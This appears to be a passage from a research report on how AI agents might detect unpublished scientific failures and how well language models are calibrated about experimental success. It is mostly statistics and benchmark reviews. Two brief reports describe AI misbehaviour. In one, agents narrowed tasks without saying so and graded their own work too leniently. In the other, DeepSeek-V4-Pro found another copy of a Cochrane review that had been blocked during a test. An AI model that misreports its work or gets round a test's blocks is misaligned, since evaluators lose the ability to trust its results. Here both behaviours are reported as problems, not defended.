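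In the model, the share of positive papers is the same whether or not the treatment works, so reading them cannot help an agent tell which is true. Real literatures are usually more informative. Suppose 60 per cent of papers are positive for useless treatments and 90 per cent for effective ones. An agent that knew these rates could require at least 16 positive papers out of 20 before reporting a benefit, and it would be wrong only about 5 per cent of the time for either kind of treatment. Reading more papers would then make it more accurate. If an agent doesn't know how many positive papers to expect for a useless treatment, stopping early is a rough substitute.

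Some systems have no way to record a failure even after finding it. Sun and Guo tested KGARevion, a published medical agent that checks claims against a fixed database of links between drugs, diseases and other entities. The database has link types for "indication" and "contraindication", but none for "no effect". KGARevion classified 59 of 70 ineffective treatments as beneficial.

#### Retracted papers

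Journals publish retraction notices to warn readers not to rely on a paper. An agent that misses the notice may treat the paper's reported success as real. However, a retraction does not prove that the approach fails, since journals also retract papers for misconduct or plagiarism.

Training data often lacks retraction notices. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models, contained about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers searched for. For 79 per cent of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

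Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on 161 prominent retracted articles. Each model labelled between 82 and 88 per cent of them as not retracted, and even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong. The models produced only 28 false reports of retraction when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound articles, so they seem to label a paper as not retracted unless they have learned of its retraction.

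Retracted papers should be a much easier problem to fix than missing null results. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, had correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers in a random sample. An agent can use OpenAlex to check all its citations within seconds, but its developers have to make sure it does.

### Looking for a failed stroke drug

To see what the different sources can add, suppose somebody asks an agent whether the stroke drug NXY-059 has already failed. Sena and colleagues' statistical method missed four unpublished animal experiments on this drug.

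A search for "NXY-059 protects the brain after stroke" would favour animal papers that report less brain damage. It would probably also find SAINT I, a large trial published in 2006 in which patients given the drug had slightly less disability. An agent that stopped there might call the drug promising. Sun and Guo's results suggest this risk is greater for well-known treatments. When both the treatment and the outcome had a standard medical heading, their agent collected about twice as many abstracts and lost a correct answer about twice as often.

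A search of ClinicalTrials.gov by drug name should reveal a second trial, SAINT II. It finished before a 2007 law required sponsors to post results, so the agent may have to follow the entry to the journal article. SAINT II was almost twice as large as SAINT I and found no benefit. Because the trial was well powered, this result settles most of the question of whether the drug works.

It does not explain why the animal results were so much better. The drug may have reached patients too late, or the animal studies may have exaggerated its effect. Conference abstracts and theses from before 2006 would be the best places to look for experiments that never became papers. The four unpublished experiments include neutral results that would make the published animal record look less impressive, but the agent might have to ask the original laboratories for them.

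Other sources would add little. Patents might compare NXY-059 with related compounds, but the applicant would have chosen comparisons that favoured the invention. A screening record listing the drug as inactive against an unrelated protein would be irrelevant to stroke. bioRxiv opened in 2013 and the Dutch animal registry in 2018, long after most of the work had ended, so the agent should infer nothing from a lack of records there. A forum post by someone who claimed to have worked on the drug might suggest whom to contact.

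This is an easy case because the failure was a large, named trial. If a laboratory had dropped the drug after two disappointing experiments in rats, there would be no trial to register and perhaps no paper. An agent's best chance of finding the result would then be a page in a thesis whose title is about something else.

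## Can failure be inferred from changed methods, falling citations and abandoned projects?

If the two disappointing rat experiments never appeared in a thesis either, an agent can infer their results only from what the laboratory did later. The group may have stopped mentioning the drug or used a different one in its next paper. Experienced scientists regularly draw conclusions from such signs. An agent can check far more of them than a person can, but most can be explained without a failed experiment, so it has to decide how much weight to give each one.

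### Two signs with one cause

Suppose a laboratory reports that a new additive seems to help its enzyme crystallise, and then publishes nothing more about it for five years. This kind of silence can mean more than the lack of any paper, because somebody has clearly tried the additive. The agent starts with even odds that the additive failed in further tests. It estimates that five years of silence would follow 80 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of successes. All these numbers are invented. Because the starting odds are even, they cancel out, and the chance that the additive failed is

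0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 73 per cent

The likelihood ratio of the silence is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7.

The agent then notices that the laboratory's later papers use a different additive. Suppose laboratories switch additives twice as often after a failure as after a success. If the two signs were independent, the agent could multiply their likelihood ratios, and the odds of failure would be 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84 per cent.

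They probably aren't independent. If the student who worked on the additive left, the laboratory might stop using it and stop writing about it, even if it worked. Here is how that could turn out for 2,000 laboratories:

| | Additive failed | Additive worked |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switched to another additive | 600 | 300 |
| Published nothing more | 800 | 300 |
| Did both | 528 | 165 |

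Overall, a switch is still twice as common after a failure as after a success. But among the laboratories that went silent, 66 per cent switched after a failure and 55 per cent after a success, a ratio of only 1.2. Of the 693 laboratories that went silent and switched, 528 (76 per cent) had seen the additive fail, so the switch adds three percentage points to the estimate instead of eleven.

The error grows with the number of signs. An agent that found ten traces of the same student's departure and gave each a ratio of 2 would reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the additive had failed. It would be safer to group signs that could share a cause and count each group roughly once.

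Like a missing paper, silence about a project is weaker evidence of failure if successful projects often go quiet too. If 60 per cent of them did, the chance of failure would rise only to 57 per cent. The more explanations a sign has other than failure, the closer its likelihood ratio is to 1.

| Sign | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|
| A laboratory changes its method without giving a reason | A better or cheaper tool arrived; the supplier stopped making the old product; a new colleague brought different habits |
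| A paper's citations fall | The result is now common knowledge; people cite a newer review instead; the field's interests changed |
| A promised follow-up never appears | Funding ended; the student left; the work moved into a company; the paper is slow |
| A drug programme stalls | Too few patients enrolled; the company merged or ran out of money; managers preferred another drug |
| An experiment in a preprint is missing from the published paper | The journal wanted a shorter paper; reviewers thought it irrelevant; the authors saved it for another article |

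### Changed methods and missing experiments

An agent can look for method drift by extracting the reagents, settings and equipment from each of a laboratory's papers, ordering them by date and flagging unexplained changes. Unlike most indirect signs of failure, a change of method may hint at what went wrong. If a laboratory that adds calcium to its samples switches from phosphate buffer to HEPES, another common buffer, a chemist would suspect that the calcium and phosphate had been forming a solid. But the laboratory may have switched only because it bought a kit that came with HEPES.

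The timing of a change in methods can help show why it happened. If most laboratories in a field switch within a year or two of a product launch, they probably switched because the new product is better. When one laboratory switches alone, halfway through a project, to a slower or more expensive method, the change is harder to explain unless the first method was failing.

Criticism of methods may be rare in print, in which case an unexplained change of method could be the only public sign of a problem. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, studied 762,355 citations in the *Journal of Immunology*. They trained software on 15,000 hand-labelled examples to identify negative citations, those that disagreed with earlier work or reported a failure to repeat it. About 84 per cent of the negative citations were in results and discussion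 sections, compared with 42 per cent of the others, so they mostly concerned findings. The software might have missed criticism of methods that was worded more subtly, but a comparison of the wording in different sections found no sign of this.

Drift can also be invisible, because many papers, like those in the cancer replication project, don't say exactly which product a laboratory used.

Comparing a preprint with the published paper is easier because an agent can usually get both texts. The most informative change is probably a result that shrinks between versions, for example when the authors add more animals and the effect halves. An experiment that disappears is more ambiguous, because an agent can only guess how often missing experiments had failed unless it asks the authors. The comparison also covers only work that became a paper, so it can't reveal a project that produced nothing.

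### Follow-ups that never appear

Scientific papers often end with plans for future work. An agent could collect these plans and search for later papers that carry them out. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) automated something similar for 32,559 papers on AI. Their software finds sentences that state a limitation, propose future work or dispute a claim, checks each sentence against the surrounding text, and links the paper to others on related subjects. Of the 573,126 links, 33.2 per cent are labelled "limit addressed", 7.6 per cent "future realized" and 1.5 per cent "dispute".

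A proposal with no "future realized" link may be a follow-up that never appeared, or the software may have missed the link. The labels are also not very reliable. Three people checked a sample of 300 links, and the majority agreed with the label 79.9 per cent of the time. The sample matched the overall mix of labels, so it can have included only four or five disputes, the label most relevant to failure. The accuracy of that label is therefore almost unknown. Nobody has shown that the method works on biology papers, where a plan may take years of laboratory work.

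A lack of follow-up is also normal. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 prominent clinical studies.

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) come close to measuring how well a lack of later supporting papers predicts that a finding will fail to replicate. They compared 51,292 published claims that a chemical raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with a large screen in which robots had measured such effects directly. They counted a claim as replicated if the direction matched, so guessing would succeed about half the time. Among effects that were consistent across the conditions in the screen, claims with low support in the literature, essentially those reported in one paper, replicated 60.1 per cent of the time.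 For claims that later gained strong support, the first published finding replicated 72 per cent of the time.

This difference is less useful than it looks because so few claims are followed up. About 89 per cent of the claims appeared in only one paper, and these outnumbered claims with three or more supporting findings by about 30 to 1. Pooling the two groups in that proportion gives a replication rate of about 60.5 per cent. Learning that nobody followed up a claim would therefore lower its chance of replicating only to about 60.1 per cent, while learning that several papers had confirmed it would raise the chance by more than 11 points.

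Danchev and colleagues suspect that many claims reported in only one paper arose by chance, and that later tests of them failed and were never published. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* surveyed researchers in several disciplines and found that it was surprisingly common for them to lose confidence in one of their own published findings, but that they rarely made their doubts public.

An agent could instead attempt the missing follow-up, at least when the work needs only a computer. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested this with 15 papers from US national laboratories whose authors had proposed the next step. As of October 2026, the agents' follow-up papers were incomplete and unreliable. The paper attributes this to agents that tended to check their own work too leniently, not go back and change course, and narrow the task without saying so. If an agent fails at most follow-ups whether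 or not the idea is sound, its failure is weak evidence against the idea, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Stopped trials and stalled drugs

Drug trials offer better data on abandoned projects, because sponsors usually tell the registry why they stopped. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) classified 28,561 stopped trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, using a language model trained on several thousand hand-sorted reasons. The most common reason was too few patients, at 36.7 per cent. Only 7.6 per cent stopped because the drug seemed not to work or the trial was unlikely to show a benefit, and 3.4 per cent stopped over safety or side effects.

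A smaller dataset gives a higher share. *Public-private partnerships influencing the initiation and duration of clinical trials* sorted 94 discontinued trials of treatments for neglected tropical diseases. Twenty-four had stopped for scientific reasons, 33 for logistical ones, nine over funding and eight over politics. Sponsors gave no specific reason for the other 20. In both datasets, most of the reasons sponsors gave were unrelated to whether the drug worked.

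#### When the stated reason isn't the whole reason

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also looked at whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease it was meant to treat. Drugs with this support are more likely to progress through trials. As expected, the odds of genetic support were 39 per cent lower for trials that stopped for lack of efficacy. Trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic showed no difference, which makes sense because the pandemic disrupted trials whether or not the drugs worked.

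Surprisingly, trials stopped for low enrolment also had weaker genetic support, though there is no obvious reason why a drug's biology should affect how many patients sign up. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suggest that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave for stopping. Another possibility is that diseases with little genetic evidence are also ones for which patients are hard to find. An agent should not rule out a problem with the drug when the stated reason is "slow recruitment", but the finding doesn't show which trials had a hidden problem.

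The reasons trials stop also vary by phase. Stops for lack of efficacy were relatively more common in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. Stops because the study or a key person had moved were more than twice as common in early phase I. An agent should therefore treat an unexplained stop as stronger evidence of failure in a late-phase trial.

*Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* describes an optional box where sponsors can explain in up to 160 characters why they stopped a trial. The reviewers who classified these explanations had planned to separate efficacy reasons from safety reasons but often couldn't, because sponsors wrote about the balance of risks and benefits. The people who labelled reasons for Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also disagreed about some of them. The team's model for classifying the reasons scored 0.91 out of 1 on a combined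 measure of precision and recall in cross-validation on the labelled examples, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on new ones, depending on whose labels they used.

Stopping a trial may not be permanent, either. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* explains that in China's registry, a trial can restart if its sponsor halted it, but not if the regulator did.

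Some drug programmes stall even though no trial was stopped early. For example, a company may finish a phase II trial, post no results and never begin phase III. This is probably a stronger sign of failure than an early stop, since Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite a report that poor efficacy or safety accounts for 79 per cent of clinical setbacks. An agent could check whether the company was short of money and whether anyone else took up the drug. If a bankrupt company offered a promising drug for sale and nobody bought it, bankruptcy would be a less convincing explanation for the stall.

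### Falling citations

Evidence is mixed on whether scientists stop citing work that doesn't hold up, and most of it comes from psychology and economics.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. This gap existed before the replication results came out, when an agent would have had to rely on indirect signs, and it did not change significantly afterwards. Only 12 per cent of the later citations they examined acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting findings, which would attract more citations.

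Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a different conclusion with 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared citations after each failure with the number their model predicted without the failure. The average fell from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, or 14 per cent, and the drop grew over time. Both studies can be right, because a popular paper can lose some citations and still have more than other papers. Clark and colleagues note that other events, such as criticism of the same line of research, may have contributed to the decline.

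A drop of this size would be very hard to detect in a single paper. Suppose an agent somehow knew that a paper would get an average of 24.1 citations a year if its finding was sound and 20.8 if it was not, with only chance variation around those averages. The paper gets 21 this year. Using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the likelihood ratio is

(20.8 / 24.1)²¹ × e^(24.1 − 20.8) ≈ 1.2

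which raises the chance of failure from 50 to 55 per cent. Real citation counts vary more than this, so the true ratio would be even closer to 1. And these were failures that anybody could read about. One that stayed in a notebook would presumably affect citations less.

A paper's citations can rise because people reject it. Heibi and Peroni (2020), in *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles*, followed a notorious 1998 paper that suggested a link between childhood vaccines and autism. Its citations kept growing over two decades, and a growing share of them mentioned the retraction. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* classified 1,153 works that cited the same paper and found that 72.7 per cent were negative and 8.2 per cent affirmative. Few papers are this famous, however, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite evidence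 that retraction usually reduces citations. Researchers can also keep citing flawed ideas approvingly. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists examples that have spread through academic papers for decades, such as the theory that people have different "learning styles".

In biology, it isn't clear whether irreproducible work gets fewer citations. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible computer models from 2013 to 2020 received 3.4 more citations on average than the others. But when the drug company Amgen tried to repeat 53 cancer studies and succeeded with only six, the irreproducible ones had attracted more citations, according to *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*. An agent that treated low citations as a sign of failure would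 therefore be right about the systems biology models but wrong about the cancer studies.

Most papers with few citations never had many. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40 per cent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, and that citation counts do not predict whether a finding will replicate.

Reading the citations should work better than counting them. A sentence saying that another laboratory could not repeat a result is much stronger evidence of failure than a small decline in citations, but such sentences are rare. In the immunology study, only 2.4 per cent of citations were negative, and 7.1 per cent of the cited papers received at least one. Catalini and colleagues compared these criticised papers with similar ones and found only a small loss of citations, which appeared eight or more years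 after the first criticism.

Critics tended to be coauthors of the scientists they criticised, or coauthors of those coauthors, but to work more than 150 miles away. Catalini and colleagues suggest that scientists may prefer to raise doubts with local colleagues in person. If so, published criticism will seldom come from local colleagues, who are the most likely to have heard about a failure.

An agent should also check whether the papers supporting a finding share authors. Danchev and colleagues found that pairs of papers with a common author disagreed about the direction of an effect only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for pairs without one. Three supportive papers from the same group are therefore much less reassuring than three from unconnected groups.

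### Can software combine the signs?

An agent can combine several signs. Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, used software to extract claims about how genes affect each other from roughly 200,000 abstracts, and checked them against the same robotic screen. They then tried to predict the results from publication patterns, such as how many separate communities had studied an interaction, for how long, and how prestigious the journals were.

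The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models barely beat guessing at predicting whether an effect existed, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.58 on two sets of claims. When there was an effect, they were much better at predicting whether its reported direction was correct, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.77. Claims supported by several independent communities were more likely to be right, but the prestige of journals and scientists did not help with prediction.

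These models did worst at predicting whether an effect exists, which is mostly what someone looking for null results needs to know. The low scores may partly reflect errors in the screen used to check the predictions, since an effect that occurs in only a few cell types may look absent on average. But Belikov and colleagues worked with thousands of claims, and the models should have done better if publication patterns clearly showed which effects were absent.

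A language model could also read the papers and judge the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this on hypotheses from three areas of biology, including whether a given drug raises or lowers the activity of a given gene in cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses are true. The model receives up to 16 related results, one at a time, and after each one estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

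Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but the probabilities they gave were poor. Igoe and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Neither model did significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. Both tended to underestimate the chance that a hypothesis was true, which could produce false alarms in a search for failures.

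The models also overreacted to evidence, and the order in which they saw it affected their answers. In the crystallisation example, a model that squared the correct likelihood ratio would use about 7 instead of 2.7 for the five years of silence, and would put the chance of failure at 88 per cent instead of 73.

Igoe and colleagues improved predictions by training an open model on past cases and penalising poor probabilities. Their best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.82. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained fairly well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. An agent would therefore probably need training on failures in the field where it works. Its task would also be harder, because the models in this test saw actual experimental results, which are much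 less ambiguous than a laboratory's switch to another buffer.

### Why did it fail?

Even when an agent correctly infers that a method failed, it usually can't infer why, which is what the next laboratory most needs to know. Suppose half of failed additives don't help crystals form and the other half clog the robot that sets up the drops. Either problem could make a laboratory stop mentioning the additive and switch to something else. If these signs are equally common in both cases, the agent's 76 per cent chance of failure divides into 38 per cent for each cause. A laboratory should avoid an additive that doesn't help crystals form, but it could try one that clogs the robot by setting up the drops by hand.

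Collecting more of the same signs would not change this even split. To identify a cause, the agent needs a sign that is more common with one cause than another, such as a laboratory keeping the additive but replacing the robot. Such signs are rare. Likewise, a stalled drug programme could mean that the drug did nothing, the dose was too low or patients received it too late. An agent that finds only indirect signs should report a probable failure of unknown cause and suggest a cheap test or someone to ask.

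### What a fair test would look like

To test whether failure can be inferred from indirect signs, researchers could hide known failures from an agent and see whether it recovers them without too many false alarms. Nobody appears to have done this yet, though some existing tests are similar. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents run experiments to rediscover findings from published papers, but the findings are not hidden failures. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the results with the original claims. This checks a claim directly, whereas an agent looking for an unpublished failure has no data to reanalyse.

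Stopped drug trials would be an easy place to start. Testers could give an agent the registry entries with the stated reasons removed, along with the literature up to the day each trial stopped, and ask it which trials stopped for lack of efficacy and which stopped because of the pandemic. All the trials would have to come from the same months, or the agent could score well just by noticing which ones stopped in the spring of 2020. Testers should probably leave out trials whose stated reason was low enrolment, since nobody knows how often the real reason was doubt about the drug.

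Researchers could check inferences about failure in laboratory research against ReproSci's *Fly immunity*, a public database of claims from 400 articles, published between 1959 and 2011, on how fruit flies fight infection. Its organisers classified each claim by whether later studies had verified it, challenged it, given mixed results or left it uncontested. They have also been testing some of the uncontested claims in the laboratory. These are useful test cases because no verdict on them had been published before the new experiments. The team favoured claims that looked suspicious or were easy to test, so the sample is not random.

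The agent must not already know the answers. Even if the relevant papers are deleted, the model may have been trained on them, or the agent may find another copy, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did with a blocked Cochrane review. The safest failures to use are those that first became public after the model's training ended.

Scoring has to penalise false alarms. Suppose a test contains 1,000 approaches, of which 100 failed, and the agent correctly flags 70 of the failures. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 900 successes, 90 of its 160 warnings are wrong, compared with 18 of 88 if it flags only 2 per cent. The agent's probabilities should also achieve a Brier score below 0.09, which is the score for giving every approach a 10 per cent chance of having failed.

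The successes should include many that look like failures, such as a sound method that a laboratory dropped when a student left, or a drug that one company abandoned and another later brought to market. Otherwise an agent could do well by flagging every discontinued project as a failure. Testers could also remove one kind of sign at a time and see how much the score falls. The results would begin to replace guessed likelihood ratios, such as the 2 for a change of method, with measured ones.

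## Do AI systems expect too much success?

To judge whether an approach has probably failed, an agent needs a starting estimate of how often such approaches work. An estimate taken from journals may be far too high. In the earlier crystallisation example, 67 per cent of the additives in the literature worked, but only 20 per cent of those that laboratories had tested did. A language model that had learned the first figure would recommend too many additives and would too rarely suspect that one had failed.

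Lee hypothesizes that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed because their training data contains mostly positive results. The literature is skewed enough to make this plausible. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96 per cent of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known. A model trained only on the standard papers might predict that hypotheses hold up about twice as often as they do.

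However, models learn from more than individual papers. Lee also cites the well-known figure that over 90 per cent of drugs entering clinical trials never reach approval, and a model can learn from that figure as easily as from a paper about a promising drug. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, which may change its predictions again. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models end up too optimistic.

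### Lee's two experiments

In Lee's first proposed experiment, several language models would read what was known at the start of 200 to 500 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, including the drug, disease, phase and design. They would then estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of trials that failed, and proposes to measure the AUC, the distribution of predictions for the failed trials, and differences between phases.

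The first two measures can't detect optimism on their own. Suppose 30 of 100 trials succeed, and a model gives each of these a 70 per cent chance and each of the others 50 per cent. Its AUC is 1, because it ranks every success above every failure, but its average prediction is 56 per cent when only 30 per cent succeeded. A second model that gives every trial the base rate of 30 per cent isn't optimistic, even though it gives the failed trials the same chance as the successful ones. The simplest check is to compare the average prediction with the share of trials that succeeded, which Lee's data would allow.

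The second experiment would test whether records of failure improve predictions. Models would predict the outcomes of the same trials with no extra information, with related successes only, with related failures only, with both, and with both plus an analysis of why each failure happened. Lee expects predictions to be worse with successes alone than with no extra information, and best when the analysis is included.

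Nobody appears to have run either experiment as Lee describes it. In the closest studies, researchers asked models to predict trial outcomes but did not ask for probabilities.

### Predicting clinical trials

Older models predicted success for almost every clinical trial. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024), by Jin, Chen and colleagues, tested several of them on descriptions of trials and compared their predictions with the results. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 99.8 per cent of the successes but only 0.8 per cent of the failures. GPT-4 correctly predicted 6 per cent of the failures and Llama 3 predicted 9 per cent, although the GPT-4 figure comes from only about 40 trials. HINT, a program built to predict trial outcomes, correctly predicted 47 per cent of the failures but missed 42 per cent of the successes.

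Yes-or-no answers exaggerate small differences in belief, so these figures don't necessarily show extreme optimism. If 60 per cent of the trials in a set succeed, somebody who can't tell them apart will be right most often by answering "success" every time. That person would miss every failure even with a correct estimate of the base rate. GPT-3.5 may have been wildly optimistic, or it may simply have been unable to tell the trials apart.

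Newer models recognise far more failures. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on trials whose results were not yet public on a chosen date, so the models could not have read them. Most questions asked whether a treatment would do significantly better than the alternative it was compared with. It scored answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so a model that always answers "success" scores 50 per cent.

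On the later of two sets of questions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 73.7 per cent. Even if GPT-5 identified every success, it must have identified at least 47 per cent of the failures to reach that average (because 2 × 73.7 − 100 = 47.4). A model that predicted success for nearly every treatment could not have scored that high, although the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's because the trials and questions were different. The models did less well when asked whether a trial would meet a particular goal. GPT-5 scored 58 per cent on those questions, while a random forest, a much simpler statistical method trained on past trials, scored 66 per cent.

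Wang and colleagues also tried something close to one condition of Lee's second experiment. They gave the models about 15 similar completed trials with their results, good or bad. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the questions about goals from 58 to 63 per cent, but barely changed either model's score on the questions about superiority. The researchers did not separate successes from failures or explain why trials had failed, so Lee's main predictions remain untested.

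In preliminary work, giving models animal and observational studies consistently made their predictions worse. Publication bias could explain this, since the published animal experiments on stroke drugs exaggerated the benefits. But animal results may also predict human results poorly for reasons unrelated to publication.

### Predicting results that were published

Clinical trials are unusual because registries list the failures. Tests that cover the rest of biology mostly draw their questions from papers.

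The most ambitious study is *SciPredict* (2026). Sehwag, Lau and colleagues collected 405 tasks, half of them in biology, from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each task describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and the model has to predict the result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The models had no web access, so they could not look up the papers.

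The 15 models tested predicted between 14 and 26 per cent of the results correctly, and experts in their own specialities predicted about 20 per cent. The experts were much better at judging which of their answers to trust. They rated each task from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever feasibility rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no better at indicating which answers were right.

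The experts' ratings also predicted which tasks the models would get right. A laboratory could therefore ask a specialist whether a question is predictable before asking a model to answer it. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but notes that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

*SciPredict* shows that these models were overconfident, which is different from being optimistic about experiments. A model can be wrongly confident that an additive will fail. The benchmark can't show whether models expect too much success, because all its tasks come from published work.

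This matters because a test drawn from the literature rewards a model for sharing the literature's bias. In the crystallisation example, suppose one model gives every additive a 67 per cent chance of working, the success rate in print, and another gives every additive 20 per cent, the true base rate. Their Brier scores depend on which additives the testers use:

| Chance the model gives each additive | Brier score on the 24 published additives | Brier score on all 100 additives tested |
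|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Lower scores are better, so testers who used only the published additives would prefer the wrong model. A student planning experiments would need the other model, because the student will choose among additives that journals have not yet filtered.

The same problem affects BrainBench, an earlier test that made language models look like excellent forecasters. It shows a model two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered one. The version whose text is less surprising to the model counts as its choice. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models chose correctly more often than neuroscientists did. The models were also more accurate when they were more confident, unlike those in *SciPredict*. This may be because BrainBench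 calculates confidence from how much more surprising one version is than the other, whereas in *SciPredict* the model rates its own confidence.

Choosing the real abstract requires some knowledge of what neuroscientists find and publish, but not a good estimate of how often experiments fail. It may not even require reading the way people do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench.

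AI models don't all err in the same direction, as they should if they had all inherited the same optimism from journals. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. The true statements came from real papers and benchmark results, and the false ones were altered versions of these. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three leaned towards "no". None scored above 53 per cent, although answering "no" every time would have scored 57 per cent.

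All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Some of this apparent pessimism could come from how the test was built. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks each of many advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, and so predicts two and a half years for all of them. If the testers include only the advances that arrived within two years, the average wait will be one year, and the forecaster will seem a year and a half too pessimistic.

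### Probabilities that were too low

The benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, in which models saw related experimental results one at a time, addresses the question more directly because it requires probabilities and mostly avoids the publication filter. Its 96,000 training hypotheses and 6,000 test hypotheses come from three kinds of data. The first is a screen of how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, and the second comes from experiments that knock out genes one by one to see which ones cancer cells depend on. Both record the result of each test, including when there was no effect. The third is a catalogue of links between DNA variants and human traits, which still has some of the filter because it is compiled from published studies.

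Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are the newest models in any of the tests described here, though stronger ones have come out since. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well but generally underestimated how likely each was to come true. If Lee's hypothesis were right, we would expect them to overestimate it.

The way the benchmark was put together may be partly responsible. Igoe and colleagues deliberately made half the hypotheses true, while in the original data far fewer may be. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) uses questions from the same drug screen, Tahoe-100M, and there the correct answer was "yes" for only 29 per cent. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for questions like those, and gives a certain hypothesis a 30 per cent chance. If the testers then select questions so that half the answers are "yes", the odds should become

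0.30 / 0.70 × 0.71 / 0.29 ≈ 1.05

which is a probability of 51 per cent. The model's 30 per cent would count as much too low, even though it was right about the world the questions came from. The figure of 29 per cent may not apply exactly to the hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues started from, but any base rate below one half would have a similar effect.

They tested this explanation by telling the models to start from a probability of 50 per cent. The probabilities improved modestly, but the models became worse at ranking the hypotheses. So either the even split is only part of the problem or the models are bad at applying a base rate they are given. If they are bad at applying base rates, telling an agent how often experiments fail may not correct its optimism.

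*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* found the opposite error in the same drug screen. Its prompts asked models to reason about the biological mechanism and then say whether a drug would change a gene's activity. In several runs the models answered "yes" to most questions, and in some to more than 80 per cent, although "yes" was correct for only 29 per cent. The paper suggests that a model asked for a mechanism can usually produce a plausible one and then treats it as evidence. Most genes can be linked to most drugs in some way, for example through the cell's general response to stress.

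The even split can't account for this difference. A model that gave most of these hypotheses less than a 50 per cent chance should answer "no" to most of them, whatever the true rate. But the two tests used different models and prompts, and Igoe and colleagues showed their models related experimental results, some of which counted against the hypothesis. An agent may therefore be too optimistic when it reasons from mechanisms alone and too cautious when it sees data. To find out, someone would need to test the same model with and without related results in the prompt.

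#### What training for calibration changed

Igoe and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen3, called Ibis0, to give better probabilities. Simply rescaling the original model's answers improved calibration nearly as much as the training did, though it left their ranking unchanged. Much of the error therefore came from how the model expressed its confidence as numbers. Rescaling requires past cases with known outcomes, which laboratories usually lack for failures.

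Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the even split may explain why the trained model's calibration carried over to an area of biology it had not seen. The model could have learned that about half of the hypotheses in this benchmark are true, which also held in the new area.

That lesson would make it too optimistic in most laboratories. Suppose Ibis0 gives an additive an 80 per cent chance of working, and this is accurate for lists in which half the additives work. For a list in which only 10 per cent work, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/9, and the chance becomes

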